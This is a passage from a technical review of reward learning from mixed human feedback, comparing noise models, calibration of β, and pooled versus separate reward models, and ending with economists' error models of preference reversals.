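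To measure success, the researchers trained an agent on each learned reward and scored its behaviour under the true one. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, the scores were 100, 100 and 95.3 on three small grid worlds, and 97.9, 100 and 93.5 on three standard control tasks. The results for comparisons and ratings alone are less clear:

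| Task | Comparisons | Ratings | Both, with twice the answers | Comparisons, fixed budget | Ratings, fixed budget | Both, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 41.1 | 91.9 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 60.4 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.2 | 84.3 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
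| CartPole | 92.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 56.6 | 73.3 | 47.5 | 56.6 | 41.2 |

Combining all the comparisons with all the ratings beat using either set alone on four of the six tasks. When the total number of answers was equal, the advantage mostly disappeared. The combination was slightly ahead on two grids, well within the margin of error, and behind on the third grid and on LunarLander. Much of the gain in the first half of the table therefore probably came from having more data. Even with the total amount of feedback fixed, ratings helped when the other feedback was very different. On the cliff grid, ratings with demonstrations scored 99.1, against 61.6 for ratings alone and 45.4 for demonstrations alone.

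A learned reward can produce good behaviour and still be inaccurate. Baur and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards, which ranges from 0, for rewards that are equivalent for training, to 1. On the cliff grid, the reward learned from all four kinds of feedback produced a perfect score even though its distance from the true reward was 0.48.

One experiment tested the effect of assuming the wrong noise level. The simulator produced comparisons with β = 0.01, which is close to tossing a coin, while the model still assumed β = 5. On the sparse grid, the score with comparisons alone fell from 80 to 20, but with all four kinds of feedback it fell only from 100 to 90. Extra noise in the ratings lowered the score with ratings alone from 58.8 to 30 but did not lower the score with all four kinds combined. This is good evidence that other feedback can compensate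 for a kind that is noisier than expected.

However, the simulator derived every answer from one true reward and never gave the ratings a separate underlying order, so the experiment includes no one like rater 4. Baur and colleagues leave feedback from real people, which may have systematic biases, to future work.

### A rating as a comparison with a threshold

Fageot and colleagues start from comparisons and treat a rating as one more comparison, between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality. Their model is called SCoRa, for Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings. The reward of the imaginary item is a threshold θ0, which the program learns along with the other rewards. If c is the answer to a comparison of A with B, and t is a rating of A, then

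p(c) ∝ f(c) · exp(c · (r_A − r_B))

p(t) ∝ g(t) · exp(t · (r_A − θ0))

Positive answers favour A and negative ones count against it. The functions f and g, which Fageot and colleagues call root laws, describe the answers people give when the two sides are equal. If a comparison allows only the answers +1 and −1, both equally likely at a tie, the first formula becomes the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 2. If a rating scale has the values −1, 0 and +1, all equally likely at the threshold, an item one unit above the threshold gets those ratings with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

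SCoRa learns only one feature of scale use, the offset θ0. The analyst's choice of root law determines the slope and curve of the mapping. With a normal root law of variance v, a rating has mean v(r_A − θ0) and variance v, so someone who spreads their scores twice as widely as another person would also need twice the error variance. Real people could differ in one without the other. Fageot and colleagues describe SCoRa as essentially a generalisation of the image-quality model of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. This is fair for the form of the likelihoods, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimate the slope and the noise ratio from data.

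This rigidity lets SCoRa guarantee pairwise monotonicity. If one comparison of A with B changes in A's favour and all other data stay the same, the estimated gap r_A − r_B can't decrease. If one rating of A goes up, the estimated gap r_A − θ0 can't decrease. Adding a new rating raises A relative to the threshold if the rating is above the model's expected rating for A, and lowers A if it is below, so a good rating can lower the estimate for an excellent item. Fageot and colleagues also prove that changing a limited number of answers can move the estimates only by a limited amount, provided the scores are bounded.

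These results are useful to anyone running a public rating site, where a vote for an item should never lower its standing against the item it beat. They describe how the estimate responds to the data, and they hold whether or not people's ratings and choices share a reward. Given rater 4's answers, SCoRa's estimate would still move in the right direction in response to each one, and would end up at some compromise about B and C.

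Mixing ratings and comparisons worked best in simulations with several special features. The rewards for the 100 items came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few items far better than the rest. The accuracy measure weighted each item by the exponential of its true reward, so it depended almost entirely on the top items. The program first used ratings to make rough estimates, then chose pairs for comparison so that items with high estimates came up most often. A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.

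Mixing the two modes produced the largest gain when a comparison cost eight times as much as a yes-or-no answer, the items fell into five known groups, and the budget was 100,000 units. Accuracy was about 0.6 with either mode alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. The proportions hardly mattered as long as each mode received at least 10% of the budget.

Items 10 and 50 units above the threshold both get a thumbs-up every time, so even the 1,000 ratings per item that this budget allows won't separate them. If the whole budget goes to comparisons, there are no ratings to guide the choice of pairs, and most comparisons involve items that don't matter. Part of the gain from using both therefore comes from better-chosen pairs. In a simpler simulation with random pairs, normally distributed rewards, equal costs and an unweighted accuracy measure, all three strategies did about equally well, with comparisons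 alone slightly ahead.

Fageot and colleagues also fitted the model with the wrong root law, and accuracy barely changed. So a moderately wrong response mapping did little harm, at least when both modes reflected the same reward, as they did in all of these simulations.

Goldberger and Rudi use a threshold too, for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they let the two modes differ in precision:

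P(thumbs-up for A) = Φ(β0 · (r_A − θ0))

P(A over B) = Φ(β1 · (r_A − r_B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic curve used in Bradley-Terry. Each precision equals 1/√(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the extra noise in that mode. For example, if the rewards have variance 1 and the threshold lies at the average item, a rating of a random item is correct 75% of the time at β0 = 1 and 65% at β0 = 0.5.

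By design, the noise in β0 includes both the evaluator's error in judging the item and uncertainty about where the threshold lies, since one person's thumbs-up can mean more than another's. If thresholds vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 and there is no other extra noise, β0 drops from 1 to 0.71, although no individual has become less reliable. As with harsh raters and σ, the noise parameter includes differences in how people use the scale. The model could give each evaluator their own θ0, β0 and β1 if those values were known, but they generally aren't. Goldberger and Rudi leave learning them to future work because it would add another inference problem.

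Their paper also shows that in a pooled model, rating one item can change the estimates for others. Suppose A has beaten B, B has beaten C, and C has beaten D. These results link the four estimates, so a later rating of B also changes the estimates for A, C and D. With more complicated comparisons, a rating of B can even reverse the estimated order of two other items. This is efficient if ratings and comparisons share a reward. If they don't, the conflict between B's rating and its comparisons also affects the estimates for items that nobody has rated.

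### The evidence for a single reward

Goldberger and Rudi justify the shared reward on the grounds that a single latent-utility model can fit human choices and ratings well if the two are allowed to differ in signal quality. They cite Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues for this, and also for the claim that models with common parameters for all evaluators still fit well.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues assume that an item's quality, as measured by comparisons, equals a times its rating plus b. The parameter c is the noise ratio from the previous section. The researchers checked this linear relationship on two collections. For 60 compressed videos, a quality scale computed from comparisons alone had a correlation of 0.977 with one computed from average ratings. For a large collection of distorted still images, they asked 22 people to rate 175 of the pictures and removed one person as an outlier. The ratings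 had a correlation of 0.903 in absolute value with the comparison scale. The line fit all but a few of the worst images, which came out worse in comparisons than in ratings. They did not think this was enough evidence to use a curve instead.

Even with rank correlations of 0.97 for the videos and 0.92 for the images, the two scales can order some pairs differently. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the scales disagree on the order of about 7% of the video pairs and 12% of the image pairs. Random error in the averages could explain all of these disagreements, or some could be genuine reversals. The correlations can't be used to distinguish these possibilities or to draw conclusions about individuals, because both scales pool many people's answers. If half the raters had a reversal in one direction and half in the other, the averages could still agree.

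The good fit of the combined scale adds little. In both collections, the ratings hardly influenced that scale, so it correlated at 0.997 or more with the scale from comparisons alone. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the ratings were noisier in one collection and far fewer in the other.

They tested one assumption about noise directly. Comparing two versions of the same photograph seems easier than comparing distorted versions of two different photographs, so they gave the harder comparisons their own noise level. With ten participants and ten groups of six images, they found no significant difference. They did not directly test the claim that Goldberger and Rudi draw from their paper, which would require comparing the fit of a model with a shared reward to the fit of one with a separate reward for each mode. They also did not compare the fit with c free to the fit with c = 1, so they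 did not directly test the condition that signal quality must be allowed to differ.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues' main assumption is that rating and comparison experiments are both meant to recover the same latent quality. They tried several polynomial curves and found that a straight line described the relationship well. They then merged four image collections, using 571,215 comparisons and 27,676 ratings. To test the merged scale, they held back a fifth of the cross-collection comparisons at a time and used the scale to predict them. The average rank correlation between predicted quality gaps and people's choices was 0.71, against 0.56 for an earlier method that aligned collections using automatic quality measures. In 97% of held-back pairs at least one unit apart, most people preferred the image that scored higher on the merged scale.

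Two of the four collections originally came with only ratings, as did LIVE until other researchers added comparisons. The test therefore shows that ratings, after a straight-line adjustment for each collection, help predict choices not used to fit the model. They should not have helped if their order had been very different from the order in the choices. But the rival method also used a single quality scale, so the test does not show whether separate rewards would have predicted better.

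Mikhailiuk and colleagues also left out some data they had tried to include, because the quality scores were "too inconsistent" with their own measurements. This was reasonable because they wanted a clean dataset for training automatic quality measures, but the excluded collections would have been the most interesting for testing whether ratings and choices share a reward. Careless raters, a different experimental setup or a real difference in order could each have caused the inconsistency.

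The comparisons between collections were essential. The researchers also trained a neural network without them, predicting the original scores of all four collections from one common quality score, with a separate straight line for each collection. On pairs of images from different collections, the common score had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with people's choices, so designing a model with a shared reward does not guarantee that the model will learn one.

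For distorted images and videos, the evidence favours the view that ratings and choices, averaged over many people, give mostly the same order. One would expect this, because the undistorted original defines perfect quality and people in both tasks judge how far an image falls short of it. Goldberger and Rudi have in mind job applicants, award nominees and product ideas, which have no such original. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that when items have several aspects, different aspects can decide different comparisons, so people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single reward can reproduce that pattern, even for choices alone.

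The assumption that the mapping is linear has also spread by citation. *LEHA-CVQAD* adopts it because it "proved sufficient" for large datasets. The paper collected about 1.8 million comparisons of compressed videos, then gathered ratings only for the best, median and worst video in each group, along with the original. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that the rated videos in a group were already far apart in quality, so reversals between videos of similar quality had almost no chance to appear.

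### Separate rewards, combined afterwards

Several modes of feedback can also be used without a joint likelihood. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings and comparisons, with 10,000 judged items for each. They combined the models either by averaging the six predictions or by giving more weight to the models that were more certain, measuring certainty by how closely several versions of the same model agreed.

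On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination did as well as the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a walking robot, it did no better than the single kinds did on average, and sometimes worse. Baur and colleagues compared MAVRL with a plain average of separately trained models, which scored 54.9 on the cliff grid and 59.9 on LunarLander. MAVRL with all four kinds of feedback scored 100 and 93.5. They attribute the average's lower scores to combining rewards that have different scales.

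Weighting by certainty does not protect against systematic disagreement between ratings and choices. With enough of rater 4's scores, every version of the rating model would learn that B is better than C. Because their predictions would match, the rating model would get a high weight, even though rater 4's choices contradict that ranking.

One advantage of separate models over a pooled model is that disagreements stay visible until someone combines the models. An analyst can check whether the rating model and the comparison model rank the items in the same order. Averaging their rewards removes this information and can make the result depend on an arbitrary unit. Suppose the rating model puts B above C by 2, and the comparison model puts C above B by 1. The average puts B ahead by 0.5. But comparisons alone don't fix the unit of reward, so the comparison model would fit equally well with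 C ahead by 3 and β one third as large. The average would then put C ahead by 0.5.

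## Estimating a noise level for each kind of feedback

A pooled model avoids this problem of arbitrary units, but it needs a noise level for each kind of feedback. A designer can pick a default, measure the noise on tasks with known rewards, or estimate it along with the rewards when fitting the model.

Ghosal and colleagues found that most earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used the same value for every kind of feedback. Setting β to 1 can be a strong assumption, depending on the units of reward. If two options differ by 10 points, a person with β = 1 picks the worse one only about once in 22,000 tries.

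### Calibration against known rewards

Ghosal et al. (2023) were the first to study whether measuring β is worth the effort. They considered demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but not ratings.

In their calibration step, the researcher tells a person what to value, for example that blue tiles earn points and red tiles lose them. The person then gives feedback as if this were what they wanted. Since the program knows the reward, β is the only unknown in the likelihood, and the program picks the value that makes the answers most probable. Someone who picks the better of two paths in 14 of 20 comparisons, with a reward gap of 1 each time, gets an estimate of 0.85. (The usual symbol for the estimate is β̂.)

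The researchers chose four rewards at random and asked for feedback five times on each. They then used the calibrated β̂ to try to infer a new, hidden reward from five more pieces of feedback.

The tasks took place on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function assigned a value to each colour. The researchers fixed the overall size of these values and considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, few enough for a program to compute the probability of each. They treated a demonstration as a series of choices between moves, and a stop as a choice among all the moments when the person could have halted the robot.

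The researchers scored each inferred reward by planning the best behaviour for it and measuring how much true reward that behaviour lost. This loss, called regret, is 0 when the behaviour is as good as one planned with the true reward, and 1 when it is no better than acting at random. They compared a fitted model that used the calibrated β̂ with a default model that set β = 1 and an oracle that used the true β.

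For simulated people who followed the noisy-choice formula exactly, the fitted model did about as well as the oracle. It did much better than the default when people were very noisy, but all three had similar regret when people were more reliable than the default assumed.

Twenty comparisons give only a rough estimate of β. Even if every pair has the most informative reward gap, the standard error is about a third of β, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 230 comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues report an average error of 0.06 for comparisons, but not the true values of β behind that average. The fitted model comes close to the oracle, which suggests that a rough estimate is often enough.

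The same procedure could calibrate ratings. If someone scores 20 items with known rewards, an ordinary straight-line fit estimates the offset, the slope and σ, with a standard error of about 17% for σ. This would also fix the units, because the researcher chooses the rewards.

A weakness of calibration is that it measures how well people apply someone else's values. In the tile task, people know what each colour is worth and can count tiles, but people judging a chatbot's answer must also work out what they care about. A β̂ from the tile task could therefore be too high for chatbot answers. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may be difficult in some settings, though they cite a driving-simulator study in which a similar approach worked well.

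### Overestimating β

In these simulations, setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why.

If a person always picks the best option, their choice is at least as probable as any alternative under the true reward, so a low β̂ does not turn good answers into evidence for the wrong option. One claim, that the true reward is also a maximum-likelihood estimate in this case for any finite β̂, is too strong. Suppose A truly beats B by 1, another candidate reward puts A ahead by 2, and the person picks A. At β̂ = 1, this choice has probability 0.73 under the true reward and 0.88 under the other, so the other fits better.

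Another proposition is that the program becomes more confident as β̂ rises, but the proof compares only the two extremes. At β̂ = 0, the person's answers leave the program's beliefs unchanged. As β̂ grows without limit, the program rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best available. Confidence need not rise steadily between these extremes.

By the remaining proposition, if a person picks an option that is worse than the best by L, that choice has probability at most exp(−β̂L) under the true reward. For L = 1, this bound is 0.37 at β̂ = 1 and 0.007 at β̂ = 5. When β̂ is high, an ordinary mistake is therefore strong evidence against the true reward.

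The effect can be worse in a pooled model. Suppose A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, and the only other candidate reward puts B ahead by 1. A person with β = 0.5 compares them five times. B wins a majority 28% of the time; suppose it wins three to two. With the correct β̂ of 0.5, these answers favour the wrong reward by 1.6 to 1. With β̂ = 5, they favour it by 148 to 1. If the ratings favour the true reward by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 12 to 1 for the true reward with β̂ = 0.5, but 7 to 1 for the wrong reward with β̂ = 5.

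MAVRL still worked when comparisons were unexpectedly noisy, but it did much worse when demonstrations were. Baur and colleagues simulated the demonstrations with β = 0.1 while the model assumed β = 10. With all four kinds of feedback, the score fell from 100 to 38 on the cliff grid and from 100 to 50 on the sparse grid. With only comparisons and ratings, the scores had been 91.9 and 82.3, so the extra feedback apparently did more harm than good. There was only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. But a demonstration contains many choices, and at β = 10 the model treats each as nearly perfect, which may be why one demonstration outweighed all the other feedback.

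Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate of β. Their simulations support this for a single kind of feedback when only the robot's behavior matters. But underestimating β increased the error in the reward values, even where it barely changed regret. In a pooled model, setting β̂ too low for comparisons also gives the ratings too much relative weight, which makes the learned rewards worse if the ratings are less reliable than the comparisons.

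### People with systematic biases

The simulations that bear most on preference reversals used people whose mistakes had a direction. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people one of three biases when they planned a path:

| Bias | What the simulated person did |
|---|---|
| Myopia | Gave too little weight to later rewards |
| Extremal | Gave too much weight to the most intense moments |
| Optimism | Overestimated the chance that moves would turn out well (or underestimated it, in a pessimistic version) |

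Each person then chose noisily according to these distorted values, with β = 1. The default model therefore had the right noise level but the wrong values. The fitted model did not include the bias either, but it could adjust β. The oracle included the exact form of the bias.

For demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret under myopia and the extremal bias, but not under optimism. When a simulated person had both myopia and the extremal bias, regret was 0.37 for the default model, 0.11 for the fitted model and 0.05 for the oracle. The last two figures are well within each other's margins of error, but a large gap remained between the fitted model and the oracle in many of the single-bias tests.

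Since the default was the correct noise level, the fitted model did better by using a β̂ that did not match the person's actual randomness. This β̂ also reflected part of the bias, which helped because the program gave less weight to misleading demonstrations. But it therefore can't be used to measure how much the person's answers would vary if they repeated the task.

Using β to stand in for a bias can fail in two ways. First, the best β̂ may change from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on four rewards may not suit a fifth. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best β̂ varied little across rewards under myopia and much more under optimism. Second, there may be no combination of reward and β that reproduces the biased behaviour, as happened under extreme optimism.

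Even a stable β̂ and a close fit did not guarantee success. Under strong myopia, where each further step cut the weight of a reward by 90%, β̂ hardly varied and the noisy-choice formula matched the behaviour well, but the fitted model still did worse than the oracle. Nearly every candidate reward fit the behaviour equally well, so the program could not identify the true one. A low β̂ can cause this by itself, because at a low enough β every reward predicts almost random behaviour. A reward's good fit is therefore evidence of what the person values only if other rewards fit worse.

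The benefit of fitting also depended on the kind of feedback. For comparisons by myopic people, fitting substantially reduced regret within the limited range of myopia where the oracle could recover the reward. For stops, the improvement was slight and not statistically significant.

A bias can also affect one kind of feedback but not another. Someone who is too optimistic about where a slippery move will end may plan a bad route, but can still compare two finished routes correctly. Their demonstrations and comparisons would then disagree in a consistent direction. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for the unaffected kind of feedback if it could identify the bias. But they tested each biased kind of feedback separately, so their simulations don't show how a pooled model would handle the conflict.

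### Choosing what to ask

When a program can choose which feedback to request, β affects which queries it makes as well as how it interprets the answers. Ghosal and colleagues had the program pick the query with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should most narrow down the possible rewards.

The first analysis used the same β for all kinds of feedback. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were reliable, because a demonstration selects one path from a great many. When people were noisy, comparisons were more informative. A noisy demonstrator often produces one of the many paths that reveal little about the reward, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both informative. For a noisy person, the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons can therefore be the wrong order.

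Next, they set β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and tested what happened when the program used a default of 1 for choosing queries, interpreting answers, or both. Using the correct values to choose queries was particularly important here because it let the program identify comparisons as the best source. If the program then used the default to interpret the answers, it underestimated the reliability of comparisons, which was the less harmful error.

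The result changed when the true β values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops, and the default was 10. The program still mostly requested demonstrations, the most reliable kind of feedback, but the default β greatly overstated their reliability. Using the correct β to interpret the answers now mattered more.

Goldberger and Rudi studied the same problem for ratings and comparisons and found the opposite asymmetry. They set each precision from an assumed accuracy. In their setup, the precision is 0.316 for ratings if a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a random item is right 75% of the time, and 0.439 for comparisons if a comparison of two random items is right 85% of the time. Their program used these values to decide what to ask, but the simulated evaluators were sometimes more or less accurate than assumed. The table shows how much the loss from choosing the wrong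 items changed, relative to a program with the correct accuracies.

| True accuracy (ratings, comparisons) | 20 items | 80 items | 160 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 75%: the program overestimated them | −3% | −9% | −5% |
| 85%, 90%: the program underestimated them | +5% | +41% | +74% |

Overestimating accuracy did not hurt performance, but underestimating it hurt performance badly in the larger pools. Goldberger and Rudi traced the problem to ratings of good items. An item one standard deviation above average got a thumbs-up 97.5% of the time, but the program used a probability of 84%. It therefore treated several thumbs-up in a row as evidence of an exceptional item and began comparing the apparent leaders too soon. It later had to go back and get ratings for items it had neglected.

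The two results are compatible. A program that underestimates precision must infer larger rewards to explain consistent answers. Goldberger and Rudi let the rewards grow, while Ghosal and colleagues fixed their overall size, which probably limited this effect. The tasks also differ. A program searching for the best few of 160 items can waste many of its questions on the wrong ones, so the advice to prefer a low β̂ does not apply to every program that chooses its own questions.

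Goldberger and Rudi also account for the time and effort of giving feedback, counting a rating as one unit and a comparison as two or three. Ghosal and colleagues do not, so the most informative query in their study may not provide the most information for the time and effort it takes.

### Evidence from seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The researchers calibrated β on four rewards and tried to infer the fifth, holding out each reward in turn, which gave 35 trials.

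The demonstration task was deliberately difficult. The grid advanced six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if a person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

Fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was clearer when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). For comparisons alone, where people chose almost perfectly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34).

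The p-values make the evidence about people in general look stronger than it is. The test treated the 35 trials as independent, but each of the seven people contributed five, and people differ in skill. If fitting had helped all seven, a sign test with one result per person would give p = 0.016. Everyone also gave demonstrations before comparisons, so practice and fatigue may have contributed to the difference between the two.

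The study shows that calibration can work with real mistakes when one interface is much harder than the other. It is weak evidence about how large the benefit would be elsewhere, and no evidence about ratings. Because the researchers supplied the rewards, the study also can't show whether people's own values change between kinds of feedback.

### Estimating noise without known rewards

Outside a calibration task, a program has to estimate the noise and the rewards from the same answers. Ghosal and colleagues suggest averaging over the unknown reward. On their grid, for each value of β it tries, a program would compute the probability of the answers under each of the 1,000 candidate rewards and average these probabilities. It would then keep the β with the highest average. This is practical there because the list of candidates is short and the size of the rewards is fixed.

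Shejole and colleagues alternate between estimating the rewards and estimating each worker's β. They start with rough rewards and estimate each β from how often that worker picks the item with the higher reward. They then re-estimate the rewards, weighting each comparison roughly in proportion to the square of the worker's β, and repeat both steps. If a worker picks the better item in seven of ten comparisons with a reward gap of 1, and the rewards are held fixed, successive updates of β are 0.80, 0.84 and 0.85.

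Each round increases the likelihood, but the program can converge to a solution that is not the best overall. Shejole and colleagues prove a limit on the error within each round, but only for rewards between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, even an ideal worker picks the better item at most 55% of the time.

Known answers added little in the paper's tests on real data. CrowdBT, an older method that needs some questions with known answers to get started, scored 0.04 percentage points below the paper's method on the ages of faces and 0.4 points above it on the difficulty of reading passages. The two methods use different formulas for unreliable workers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration.

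A noise level for each kind of feedback should be easier to estimate than one for each worker, because every answer of that kind contributes to it. The face dataset has only about 61 comparisons per worker, but sampling error would be a minor concern if all the workers' answers were pooled. The main difficulty is that the fitted noise may include a bias, as it did for the simulated myopic people.

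Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who fitted their noise ratio to human data back in 2019, have made their code public as *pwcmp rating unified*. Recent methods have added more kinds of feedback and better ways to choose questions, but most assume the noise levels:

| Work | Feedback | Source of the noise levels | Tested on human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2019 | Ratings, comparisons | Fitted with the rewards | Yes |
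| Ghosal and colleagues, 2022 | Demonstrations, comparisons, stops | Calibrated on known rewards | Seven people, no stops |
| Metz and colleagues, 2025 | Six kinds, including ratings | Chosen by the researchers | No |
| Baur and colleagues, 2026 | Demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, stops | Chosen by the researchers | No |
| Fageot and colleagues, 2026 | Ratings, comparisons | Set by the chosen root laws | No |
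| Goldberger and Rudi, 2026 | Ratings, comparisons | Derived from assumed accuracies | No |
| Shejole and colleagues, 2026 | Comparisons | Fitted for each worker | Yes |

None of the 2025 and 2026 works in the table uses human data to fit separate noise levels for ratings and comparisons. Metz and colleagues assume error-free comparisons in their main experiments, then add artificial noise to every kind of feedback. They call for studies with people to find realistic noise levels. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses a single β in its general formula for feedback.

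*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes an experiment in which eight people rated stretches of simulated behaviour. They often gave different ratings to stretches that earned similar rewards in the task, and agents trained on their ratings did slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. The paper attributes the gap to human noise, but the raters may also have cared about something the task's reward left out, such as how smoothly the agent moved. Calibrating σ against the task's reward would count both the raters' inconsistency and these preferences as noise, and only repeated ratings of the same stretches could separate the two.

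## Economists' error models of preference reversals

In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random errors alone could explain why people's choices conflicted with the prices they gave. Their model, which had one true preference and a separate error rate for each task, is the closest precedent for a pooled model with a separate noise parameter for each feedback mode.

### One true preference and two error rates

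In this model, a share q of people truly prefer the P-bet (a high chance of a modest prize), and everyone else truly prefers the $-bet (a lower chance of a larger one). A person chooses the wrong bet with probability r and puts the higher price on the wrong bet with probability s. The two errors are independent. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, works out the probability of each combination of answers:

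| | Prices P-bet higher | Prices $-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses P-bet | q(1 − r)(1 − s) + (1 − q)rs | q(1 − r)s + (1 − q)r(1 − s) |
| Chooses $-bet | (1 − q)(1 − r)s + qr(1 − s) | (1 − q)(1 − r)(1 − s) + qrs |

Economists call it a standard reversal when someone chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher, and a nonstandard reversal when someone chooses the $-bet but prices the P-bet higher. A standard reversal can come from someone who prefers the P-bet but makes an error in pricing, or from someone who prefers the $-bet but makes an error in choosing.

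To see which kind of reversal should be more common, subtract one cell from the other. The term (1 − r)s has weight q in the standard cell and 1 − q in the nonstandard cell. The term r(1 − s) has these weights the other way round. The difference is therefore (2q − 1)[(1 − r)s − r(1 − s)], which simplifies to

standard − nonstandard = (2q − 1)(s − r)

The model predicts equal rates of standard and nonstandard reversals only if people's true preferences split evenly between the bets or choices and price orderings have the same error rate. Suppose 80% of people truly prefer the P-bet, 10% of choices are wrong and 40% of price orderings are wrong. The model then predicts 30% standard reversals and 12% nonstandard ones. So errors that favor neither bet can still produce mostly standard reversals.

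This happens because errors move any majority closer to an even split, and the noisier task moves it further. In the example, the 80% majority for the P-bet shrinks to 74% in the choices and 56% in the prices. These shares differ by 18 points, the same as the difference between 30% and 12%. The two differences are equal in any dataset because both shares include the people who favoured the P-bet in both tasks, so that group cancels out when one share is subtracted from the other.

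The model also predicts reversal rates of 30% and 12% under the opposite assumptions, where only 20% of people prefer the P-bet, 40% of choices are wrong and 10% of price orderings are wrong. Most of the noise is in the prices in the first case and in the choices in the second. Only the overall share of people choosing the P-bet, 74% in the first case and 44% in the second, distinguishes the two.

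For a single pair of items, r and s carry the same information as β and σ. If one item's reward exceeds the other's by g, the Bradley-Terry rule gives r = 1/(1 + exp(βg)), and the linear rating model with normal errors gives s = Φ(−bg/(σ√2)), where b is the rating slope. Both error rates are below one half if β and b are positive.

### What the two error rates cannot fit

The two kinds of reversal together make up a share r + s − 2rs of the sample, which equals ½ − ½(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s). If both error rates are below one half, this total is also below one half. Under the same condition, errors cannot turn a majority preference into a minority one, so if most choices favour the P-bet, most price orderings must favour it too.

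One half is a natural upper limit on the error rate for choices. Someone who misunderstands the question or stops paying attention guesses between the two bets, and even a person who always guesses is wrong only half the time.

The ceiling is less secure for prices, as Braga shows with a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. Suppose an inattentive person names any amount between zero and the prize, all equally likely. The price of the £32 bet will then be higher 87.5% of the time, simply because there is more room for it to be high. Someone who truly prefers the £8 bet would nearly always get the price order wrong, and someone who prefers the £32 bet would seldom do so. If this person also chose at random, the result would be 43.8% standard and 6.3% nonstandard reversals, which looks a lot like the classic pattern. Braga considers such wild prices too extreme to be common, and most pricing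 errors are probably smaller. But the example does cast doubt on the assumption that s is the same whichever bet a person prefers. (Two items rated on the same 1 to 5 scale have equal room, so this particular asymmetry would not carry over to ratings.)

The model has three parameters, and the data provide only three free frequencies because the four cells sum to 1. When an exact solution exists, the perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the model, which can be tested only by repeating the questions. For example, the model predicts that someone who faces the same choice twice will switch bets with probability 2r(1 − r), whichever bet they truly prefer.

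Lichtenstein and Slovic's equations have no exact solution for some datasets. For their first experiment, the equations gave q(1 − q) = 0.295, but this product cannot exceed 0.25 for any share q. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore used q = 0.5, the nearest possible value. At q = 0.5, the model predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common, whatever the error rates. The observed frequencies were far from equal, so they rejected the model.

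Braga objects that this tested only q = 0.5, and instead searches for the best values of all three parameters, with r at most one half. For the first experiment, the best fit has q = 0.12, r = 0.46 and s = 0. As in the earlier rough fit to these data, the prices are free of error and the choices are almost random. The model then predicts about 40.5% standard and 5.5% nonstandard reversals, against the observed 42.5% and 3.1%. With 1,038 judgements, these differences are large enough for the statistical test to reject the model decisively. Braga's tests also reject it for the other two experiments, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.01. The tests treat all the judgements as independent, although each person contributed six, so these two rejections are weaker than the p-values imply. A stronger objection to the fit is that r = 0.46 means people were guessing in 92% of their choices, yet the people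 who chose the P-bet had rated their preference as strong.

The model does better on data from an auction experiment by Braga and Chris Starmer. In one group, the price was the second-best bid, and in the other it was the second-to-last bid. Everyone bid for each bet five times in a row, and Braga uses the final bids. In the second-price auction, 16 of 87 pairs of answers were standard reversals and 15 were nonstandard. The model fits these numbers perfectly, with 65% of people preferring the P-bet and error rates of 21% and 25%, but they have no one-sided pattern to explain. In the other auction, with 30 standard and 7 nonstandard reversals among 86 pairs, the best fit again has nearly random choices, with r = 0.43. The test rejects the model if r is limited to at most one third.

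### Blavatskyy's model of choices and prices

A constant error rate is also implausible because people rarely make mistakes when one option is obviously better. In 2009 the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy proposed a model in which the chance of an error depends on the bets, and in which prices get their randomness from the same source as choices. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, give its formula for a choice between bets A and B:

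P(A over B) = φ(u(A) − u(L)) / [φ(u(A) − u(L)) + φ(u(B) − u(L))]

Here u is the expected utility of a bet, its average payoff after allowing for the person's attitude to risk. L is the best bet that is no better than either A or B in any respect. The function φ, for which Collins and James use φ(x) = x^α, turns each bet's advantage over L into a weight.

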